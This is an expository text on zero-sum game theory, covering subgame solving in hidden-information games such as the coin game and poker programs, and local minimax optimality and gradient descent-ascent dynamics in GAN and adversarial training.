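Shapley's equation becomes v = 1/(2 − v/2), whose solution is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Larger games can nest many such roots. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that deciding whether the value of a long-run game reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a number is positive given only a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications that produces it. Thirty such steps, starting from 1, can produce a number with more than 160 million digits.

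Asadi and Chatterjee's main result is that every such game has a short certificate for its approximate values, which a computer can check in polynomial time. A near-optimal strategy can't always serve as the certificate, because it may require probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponential space. The result puts approximation for simultaneous moves in the same broad complexity class as approximation for turn-based play.

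### A coin that only one player has seen

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used a small game in 2017 to show how backward induction can fail when information is hidden. The first player sees how a fair coin lands, but the second player does not. She can sell the coin, which gains her 0.5 if it is heads and loses her 0.5 if it is tails. Or she can play, and he guesses the side. If he is right, she pays him 1, and if he is wrong, he pays her 1.

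```
                         Coin
                 heads /      \ tails
                    She        She
                   /   \      /   \
               Sell   Play  Play   Sell
                0.5     |    |     -0.5
                       He - He
                      /  \  /  \
                     H   T  H   T
                    -1   1  1  -1
```

H and T are his guesses, and the dashed line means he can't tell the two nodes apart. If he guesses heads with probability q, her expected payoff from playing is 1 − 2q when the coin is heads and 2q − 1 when it is tails.

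| He guesses heads | With heads she | With tails she | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | sells for 0.5 | plays and gets 1 | 0.75 |
| Half the time | sells for 0.5 | plays and gets 0 | 0.25 |
| A quarter of the time | gets 0.5 either way | gets −0.5 either way | 0 |
| Never | plays and gets 1 | sells for −0.5 | 0.25 |

He should guess heads a quarter of the time. If the sale prices are swapped, so that heads sells for −0.5 and tails for 0.5, then by the same calculation he should guess heads three quarters of the time. If he still guessed heads a quarter of the time, she would get 0.5 on average. His best strategy changes even though the part of the game where he guesses has the same coin, the same two guesses and the same stakes.

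Backward induction would solve the guessing first and the sale afterward. But the guessing can't be solved on its own, because his best guess depends on how often she plays with each side, and she decides that by comparing the sale prices with what she expects from his guessing. A program that assumed she plays equally often with both sides would compute the same payoff for every guess. It might then settle on guessing each side half the time, which loses him 0.25 a game.

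One option is to solve the whole game at once. In the 1990s Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel found a linear program for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Its size grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree, as long as the players remember what they knew and did. But the standard competition version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet any amount they have, has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. A program has to solve it in pieces, so it needs a sound way to divide the game.

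### Preserving what the opponent could have had

The sale prices matter to the guesser because they limit what she should be able to get by playing. A program can carry them into the guessing as constraints. With the original prices, he must keep her from getting more than 0.5 by playing heads or more than −0.5 by playing tails:

- 1 − 2q ≤ 0.5, so q is at least 1/4
- 2q − 1 ≤ −0.5, so q is at most 1/4.

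Swapping the prices changes the right-hand sides, and the only solution becomes 3/4.

In a large game, the program doesn't have the right numbers, so it starts from a rough strategy for the whole game, often called a blueprint. In 2014, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling showed how to improve part of such a strategy without making the whole easier to beat. When play reaches a certain point, the program works out how much the opponent could get from there against the blueprint with each hidden card. It then solves the rest of the game in more detail, requiring that she get no more than that with any card. To enforce this, it adds an imaginary choice at the start of the part being solved again, where she can take the old amount and end the game.

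If his blueprint is to guess heads 40% of the time, she sells heads for 0.5 and plays tails for an average loss of 0.2, so he loses 0.15 on average. Playing against this blueprint would get her an average of 0.2 with heads and −0.2 with tails. If his new strategy may not let her get more than these amounts with either side, he must again guess heads 40% of the time, so the new strategy is safe but no better than the blueprint.

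Brown and Sandholm noticed that this condition is stricter than necessary. If she plays heads against the blueprint, she gets 0.3 less than the 0.5 she could have sold it for. He can therefore let her get up to 0.5 from playing heads without making her better off than if she had sold. Any q from 0.25 to 0.4 is then safe. A rule that Matej Moravčík and colleagues published in 2016 picks the q that makes the smaller of his two margins as large as possible. That is q = 0.325, where both margins are 0.15, and it halves his expected loss against her best response to 0.075. Guessing heads a quarter of the time would reduce that loss to zero, but the rule balances the margins and doesn't measure the loss directly.

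### Values for shared beliefs

The other repair redefines a position. If both players announce their strategies but not their cards, an observer can calculate the probability of each hidden card after each move, and these shared beliefs become the position. As in any zero-sum game, announcing a maximin mixture does not reduce the expected payoff it guarantees.

In the coin game, let b be the shared probability of heads when she plays. He guesses the likelier side, so the position is worth −|2b − 1| to her. It is worth 0 when b is 1/2 and −1 when the coin is known. Working back, suppose she plays heads with probability h and tails with probability t. Her average payoff from selling and playing together is

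(t − h)/4 − |t − h|/2.

This is largest when h = t, and the game's value is 0. Swapping the prices changes the sign of the first term but not the answer. Backward induction therefore works again when applied to beliefs instead of positions. It gives the right value and shows that she must play both sides equally often to reveal nothing.

Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study a game in which a defender leads and an attacker follows. Only the attacker knows the true state, but both players know the probability the defender assigns to each state. In a single stage, the defender finds her best mixed strategy by solving a linear program that maximizes her expected payoff over the possible states, given that the attacker best-responds in each. Over several stages, she also learns something about the state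 from his moves.

Here is a small case of that problem. Money is in one of two safes, and only he knows which. Each night she guards one safe and he opens one, and he wins 1 if he opens the safe with the money and she isn't guarding it. The money is back in the same safe the next night. She sees which safe he opened, but neither player learns the results until the end.

- If he goes straight for the money on the first night, he wins half the time. On the second night she knows where the money is and he wins nothing, so his total is 1/2.
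- If he picks a safe at random on the first night, he wins a quarter of the time but gives nothing away. On the second night he goes for the money and wins half the time, for a total of 3/4.

The first plan is better for each night on its own. Zheng and colleagues handle the conflict with an approximate equilibrium, in which the follower gives up some immediate reward to keep more of his information for later. For any fixed number of stages, they can compute this equilibrium by dividing the range of possible beliefs into regions where the leader's value is linear.

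### The trap in announced strategies

In the coin game, the belief method finds her strategy but not his. When she plays both sides equally often, every guess is a best response, so a program that reasons from the belief may always guess heads. In the real game, where she announces nothing, he then loses 0.75 a game. The method also gives him the same set of acceptable guesses under both price lists, although only q = 1/4 is safe under one and only q = 3/4 under the other.

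The mistake is to assume that each player sees the other's strategy. In the announced game, if she started to play only with tails, the shared belief in heads would drop to 0 and he would guess tails. In the real game she can change her strategy without telling him. He still believes that heads and tails are equally likely, and she profits from his outdated belief. A strategy that is perfect when the opponent's strategy is visible can therefore be exploitable when the opponent's strategy is hidden.

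Garrido-Merchán calls a translation from one kind of game to another an exact reduction only if a theorem shows that it preserves both the values and the solutions. Announcing strategies in the coin game does not meet this standard. Although it preserves the value of 0, it allows the follower solutions that are unsafe in the original game.

Brown and colleagues at Facebook AI Research published a fix for this in 2020, as part of a program called ReBeL. Programs usually solve a piece of a game by simulating two players who adjust to each other over many rounds. In the coin game, the guesser switches to heads whenever the simulated seller plays heads slightly too often, and to tails whenever she plays tails too often. His guess in any single round is exploitable, but over all rounds he guesses heads close to a quarter of the time, because any other average would let her profit. ReBeL stops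 at a randomly chosen round, keeps the choice secret, and plays that round's strategy, so the opponent effectively faces the average.

### From poker to larger games

These ideas grew up around poker, where two-player hold'em served as the main test for about a decade. The results below are now history.

| Program | Year | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | 2015 | Essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. A perfect opponent would win less than 0.001 big blinds per hand | One calculation for the whole game |
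| DeepStack | 2017 | Beat professionals at no-limit hold'em over 44,000 hands | Constraints, with a neural network estimating values |
| Libratus | 2017 | Beat four top no-limit specialists by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands | A blueprint, improved during play with constraints |
| ReBeL | 2020 | Beat Dong Kim, one of those four, by 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands | Neural network values for shared beliefs |

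The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Professional players consider 0.05 big blinds per hand a large advantage, so the last three margins are large. They measure strength against particular people, though, and only the figure for Cepheus is an upper limit on what any opponent could win.

Shared beliefs are relatively easy to track in poker, because each player can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards. They are much harder to track in Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. The players have little knowledge in common, and a list of everything that either of them might consider possible soon becomes unmanageable. In 2025, Brian Hu Zhang and Sandholm presented Obscuro, a program that avoids making this list. It samples the positions that the player to move considers possible and solves a piece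 of the game built from that sample. Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player.

Stratego has even more hidden information, since each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the first move. Also in 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a program that beat the game's most successful human player. It learned a strategy for the whole game by playing against itself, then chose better moves during play by searching ahead from guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces.

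## Continuous choices and gradient methods

In some zero-sum games, each player chooses a long list of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. No one can write out a matrix or a tree for such a game, so programs look for a solution by changing the numbers in small steps. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give two examples from machine learning and point out that both are leader-follower games:

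- In adversarial training, the leader picks a classifier, such as a network that labels images. The follower then adds small disturbances to the images to make that classifier fail.
- In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the leader picks a generator, which produces artificial samples. The follower picks a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones.

By convention, the leader picks x to minimise a loss f(x, y), and the follower picks y to maximise it. If f is convex in x and concave in y, Sion's theorem implies that the order of moves does not matter, given a compact set of choices. With neural networks, f is usually neither convex in x nor concave in y.

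### Two small games

In the game f(x, y) = sin(x + y), one player chooses a real number x to minimize f, and the other chooses a real number y to maximize it. Whoever moves second can always bring the sine to the value that is best for them, so the minimizer loses 1 if she moves first and wins 1 if she moves second.

The game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, not even a local one, where neither player can gain by a small change. Wherever the sine's slope is zero, it curves the same way in x as in y, so she can gain by moving away from a peak and he can gain by moving away from a low point. If both players can randomize and hide their draws, the order of play stops mattering, because either player can make the average loss 0, whatever the other does, by drawing uniformly from one full period of the sine.

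The second game has a solution, but only for a leader and a follower. Let f = −x² + 5xy − y². For a given x, he does best with y = 5x/2, and her loss becomes

−x² + 25x²/2 − 25x²/4 = 21x²/4.

She therefore picks x = 0, and he answers with y = 0. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because if y stayed at 0, her loss would be −x² and she could lower it by changing x. She stays at 0 only because he would change y in response. If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, she breaks even by moving first and wins 1 by moving second.

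### Local minimax points

The leader's best commitment and the follower's best reply to it form a global minimax point. One always exists under the continuity and compactness conditions given earlier, but finding it is NP-hard in general. Jin and colleagues therefore define a local version. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if there is a function h, with h(δ) shrinking to 0 as δ does, such that for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of x\* and y\*,

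f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max<sub>y′ within h(δ) of y\*</sub> f(x, y′).

The first inequality means that he can't gain by a small change. The second means that if she makes a small change, he has a small reply that leaves her no better off. For a local Nash equilibrium, the right-hand side of the second inequality would be f(x, y\*), with his choice held fixed. He can always keep y\*, so every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point. In the second game, the origin is a local minimax point because he can copy her number, which gives her a loss of 3x².

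Derivatives provide a test. Write f<sub>x</sub> and f<sub>y</sub> for the slopes of f in each player's choice, and f<sub>xx</sub>, f<sub>xy</sub> and f<sub>yy</sub> for the second derivatives. At a local minimax point away from the edges of the players' ranges,

- f<sub>x</sub> = 0 and f<sub>y</sub> = 0,
- f<sub>yy</sub> ≤ 0,
- and, if f<sub>yy</sub> is below 0, f<sub>xx</sub> − f<sub>xy</sub>²/f<sub>yy</sub> ≥ 0.

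A point with zero slopes that meets the other two conditions with strict inequalities is a strict local minimax point. If the choices are vectors, the second derivatives are matrices and the last expression becomes f<sub>xx</sub> − f<sub>xy</sub>f<sub>yy</sub><sup>−1</sup>f<sub>yx</sub>, which must be positive definite.

In the second game, the last expression is −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, the curvature of 21x²/4. The −2 is f<sub>xx</sub>, and the 25/2 comes from the follower's reaction. A local Nash equilibrium would need f<sub>xx</sub> itself to be at least 0, so this point is not one.

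*Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a local minimax point that is not a Nash equilibrium. It comes from fair classification, where the leader wants to minimize the largest loss over several categories of data. The losses on two categories are x − x³ and −x³, and the follower puts weight y on the first and 1 − y on the second. At x = 0 and y = 0, the leader would gain by raising x if y stayed at 0, since that lowers the second loss. But the follower would then shift weight to the first category, whose loss rises. The paper calls a local minimax point "calm" if the follower's replies need be no larger than a fixed multiple of the leader's changes.

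### Differentiating through the follower

Let L(x) be the leader's loss after the follower's best reply r(x). When she changes x, the loss changes directly and also because his reply moves:

dL/dx = f<sub>x</sub> + f<sub>y</sub> r′(x).

His best reply keeps f<sub>y</sub> at 0 as x changes. Differentiating that condition gives f<sub>yx</sub> + f<sub>yy</sub> r′ = 0, so r′ = −f<sub>yx</sub>/f<sub>yy</sub>, which is 5/2 in the second game.

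At an exact best reply, f<sub>y</sub> is 0, so the indirect term vanishes and the leader can use f<sub>x</sub> alone, by Danskin's theorem. The theorem also applies when the reply is at a fixed limit, such as the largest disturbance allowed in an image. In adversarial training, which relies on this theorem, a program takes several steps to find a harmful disturbance, then updates the classifier as though the disturbance were fixed.

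In practice the reply is only approximate, and a small shortfall for the follower can mean a large error for the leader. Suppose he plays 5x/2 + e in the second game. The loss is then 21x²/4 − e², so he gives up only e². But the slope she computes is

f<sub>x</sub> = −2x + 5y = 21x/2 + 5e.

With e = 0.1, he is 0.01 short of his best payoff and her slope is off by 0.5. If he keeps making the same error, she settles at about x = −0.048 instead of 0.

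The indirect term corrects this. With the follower's error e, f<sub>y</sub> is −2e, and multiplying by 5/2 gives −5e, which cancels the mistake exactly. In a game that isn't quadratic, an error of order e² remains. Although the indirect term is zero in theory, it is useful because real followers respond imperfectly.

Jin and colleagues prove a bound for a leader who uses f<sub>x</sub> alone against an approximate follower. Suppose the follower always comes within ε of his best payoff, and the slopes of f change at a rate of at most ℓ. After T steps, the bound on the squared slope of a smoothed version of L is the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√T and a term, 4ℓε, that more steps don't reduce. In the second game ℓ is 7, so with a shortfall of 0.01 the second term is 0.28, which allows a slope of about 0.53 even after many steps.

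### Three learning rules

The simplest rule is gradient descent-ascent, in which both players take small steps at once, she downhill and he uphill:

x ← x − η f<sub>x</sub>, y ← y + η f<sub>y</sub>.

The second rule speeds up the follower by multiplying his step by a ratio τ. The third, from Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, gives the leader the full slope:

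x ← x − η (f<sub>x</sub> − f<sub>xy</sub> f<sub>y</sub>/f<sub>yy</sub>).

| Rule | In the game −x² + 5xy − y² | Stable resting points in general |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | Circles the origin, and drifts outward with steps of finite size | Include every strict local Nash equilibrium, but can miss strict local minimax points and include meaningless ones |
| Faster follower | Reaches the origin if τ is above 1 and the steps are small enough | For a large enough τ, a regular resting point is stable only if it is a strict local minimax point |
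| Full slope | Reaches the origin without circling | Only strict local minimax points |

In the second game, with a faster follower, the path still spirals inward until τ reaches about 23, after which it no longer circles. With τ = 2, her steps must be below 1/21, or about 0.048, for the path to converge.

Jin and colleagues proved the result for the faster follower in the limit as τ goes to infinity, excluding points where f<sub>yy</sub> is singular. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, showed that a finite ratio is enough. Each strict local minimax point has a threshold value of τ above which it is stable, and every other regular resting point becomes unstable once τ is large enough.

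The thresholds can be low. In one of Fiez and Ratliff's games, where each player picks two numbers, the only solution is unstable until τ passes 2. Another game has a resting point that solves neither the leader-follower version nor the simultaneous one. Descent-ascent converged to that point with τ = 0.75, but to a nearby Nash equilibrium with τ = 5 and τ = 12.

Computing a threshold requires knowing the resting point, so a programmer can't use this method to choose τ before finding that point. The guarantee also covers only starting positions close enough to the solution, and the rule can still end up in a cycle if it starts farther away.

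The full-slope rule needs no threshold. Near a resting point, a small error by the follower has no first-order effect on the leader's step, because of the cancellation above. The leader's progress then depends only on the curvature of L, and the follower's only on −f<sub>yy</sub>. Both are positive exactly at strict local minimax points. The proof of convergence still requires the leader's step size to shrink faster than the follower's.

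The drawback is the amount of computation. For a discriminator with a million weights, f<sub>yy</sub> has 10<sup>12</sup> entries, which is too many to write out, so a program has to solve a system of equations approximately at each step.

### What happens in GAN training

The Dirac-GAN, which Lars Mescheder and colleagues proposed in 2018, is about the smallest GAN possible. The real data are always 0, the generator always outputs one number θ, and the discriminator scores a sample by multiplying it by a single weight ω. The solution is θ = 0 and ω = 0, but descent-ascent circles it for every ratio τ. Near the solution, the loss behaves like the product θω, so f<sub>yy</sub> is 0 and the point isn't strict.

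A penalty of (μ/2)ω² on the discriminator's weight solves the problem. The rule then converges for every positive μ and every τ, provided the steps are small. Fiez and Ratliff's formula for the eigenvalues gives the speed. With μ = 0.3, the distance to the solution shrinks in continuous time like e<sup>−rt</sup>, where t is training time and r is

| Ratio τ | r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.60 |
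| 8 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.07 |

A faster discriminator helps only up to a point. After that, the generator limits progress, because its slope is gentle even when the discriminator is always up to date. In simulations, τ = 8 beat τ = 16, even though the path for τ = 8 still circled a little.

Fiez and Ratliff then trained larger GANs on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, with ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and two penalty strengths. They repeated each setting three times and scored the images by how closely their statistics matched those of real ones. A faster discriminator could improve both quality and stability, and the best ratio depended on the penalty, as in the Dirac-GAN. The experiments don't test the theorem directly, because they used a common variant of the GAN loss that isn't zero-sum and an optimiser that the theory doesn't cover.

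Fiez and colleagues first tested the full-slope rule on Stackelberg's two-firm market, where the indirect term isn't zero. With noisy slopes, ordinary gradient steps led to the simultaneous equilibrium, with outputs of 30.67 and 33.67. The full-slope rule led to the leader-follower solution, with outputs of 46 and 26, and raised the leader's profit from about 944 to about 1,048.

On GANs, their evidence favors the full slope but comes from small problems:

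- When the generator had to learn the covariance matrix of some data in 3, 9 or 25 dimensions, the full-slope rule needed fewer steps. The ordinary rule cycled.
- With data in four clusters, both rules learned the data well. Judging by the largest and smallest eigenvalues, both ended near points that were local minimax points but not Nash equilibria.
- With eight clusters and larger steps, the ordinary rule cycled and did badly until the step sizes had shrunk. It then reached what looked like a Nash equilibrium. The full-slope rule quickly reached a good solution that wasn't one.
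- On handwritten digits, the full-slope rule produced realistic images after 2,900 batches of data.

The second and third results suggest that a GAN can work well without reaching a Nash equilibrium. Comparing the rules by number of steps favors the full-slope rule, since each of its steps takes more computation. The digits experiment is also weak evidence about the value of the indirect term. To keep the calculation stable, Fiez and colleagues added a constant of 5,000 to the follower's curvature before inverting it. Unless the curvature was itself that large, the indirect term must have been close to 0.

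### When there is nothing to find

A more basic objection is that a game may have no local minimax point. Let f = y² − 2xy, with both numbers between −1 and 1. Because f curves upward in y, the follower's best reply is always −1 or 1. The leader's best commitment is x = 0, where he is indifferent between the two and she loses 1. But if she considers only small changes, she sees one of those replies at a time. She wants to raise x against y = 1 and lower it against y = −1. At x = 1, the reply y = 1 is no longer even a local best for him, and the same is true of y = −1 at x = −1. So no pair of choices is a local minimax point, and the two players keep adjusting without end.

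Jin and colleagues reply that this can't happen if every local best reply of the follower is also a global one and f curves downward strongly enough around each. The global minimax point is then a local minimax point too. Some machine learning problems meet these conditions, but nobody has shown that large neural networks do in general.

A local solution can also be a bad one. Jin and colleagues use f = 0.2xy − cos y to show that slopes need not vanish at a global minimax point. The leader picks x between −1 and 1 to minimize f, and the follower picks y between −2π and 2π to maximize it. The leader's best commitment is x = 0, where π and −π are equally good replies and she loses 1. If y starts near π and the follower makes only small changes, her slope is 0.2y, about 0.63, so she keeps lowering x until it reaches −1. He adjusts to y = 2.94, and her loss is 0.39. His best reply to x = −1,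 however, is y = −3.34, which would raise her loss to 1.65.

The apparent improvement depends on the follower not searching his whole range. If he did, he would pick y = −3.34 and the leader would lose 1.65, even though the original pair is a local Nash equilibrium. Similarly, a classifier trained against a weak attack can look robust because the attack stopped at the nearest peak of the loss.

*A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) studies games built from a finite sample of scenarios. Under the paper's assumptions, such a game has a global minimax point, but that point may stop being one when the sample grows.

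### Reaching points that are not strict

Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, point out that gradient methods can converge to strict local minimax points but often fail to converge to local minimax points where f<sub>yy</sub> is singular. Such points occur even in simple models such as the Dirac-GAN.

The extra-gradient method can do better than ordinary descent-ascent. Each player takes a trial step, measures the slope there, and uses that slope for the real step. On the game f = xy with steps of 0.1, ordinary descent-ascent increases the squared distance to the solution by 1% per step, while the extra-gradient method reduces it by almost 1%. Zhang and colleagues prove that extra-gradient methods always converge locally to non-degenerate local Nash equilibria. Reaching local minimax points is harder and generally requires two different step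 sizes, one of which can't be arbitrarily small.

Second derivatives can't settle every case either. The games xy and xy + y³ have the same first and second derivatives at the origin, but the origin is a local minimax point only in the first, because in the second the follower gains by raising y. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (November 2026) notes that earlier guarantees for non-strict local minimax points ensure only that an algorithm reaches points satisfying necessary conditions on these derivatives. Its algorithm also compares values of f directly, which detects gains like the one from y³.

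The paper proves that the algorithm converges locally to every calm local minimax point at which the full matrix of second derivatives is invertible. The Dirac-GAN's solution is such a point, even without the penalty. If the matrix is invertible at every resting point of the game and at least one calm local minimax point exists, the algorithm almost surely reaches one from any start. The paper describes this as a partial solution to the open problem because it doesn't cover games where the matrix is singular at a resting point or no calm local minimax point exists.

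Other recent work weakens the case for plain descent-ascent. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) shows that the method can fail even under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, which requires the slope to be steep wherever a player is far from the best value, so that a player who climbs alone never gets stuck. The game −x² + 5xy − y² gives an idea of why. The follower has the easiest possible problem, a single smooth hill to climb, yet descent-ascent with equal steps circles forever. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) adds that the noisy version, which is needed for training on random batches of data, isn't the best available method for this class of games.
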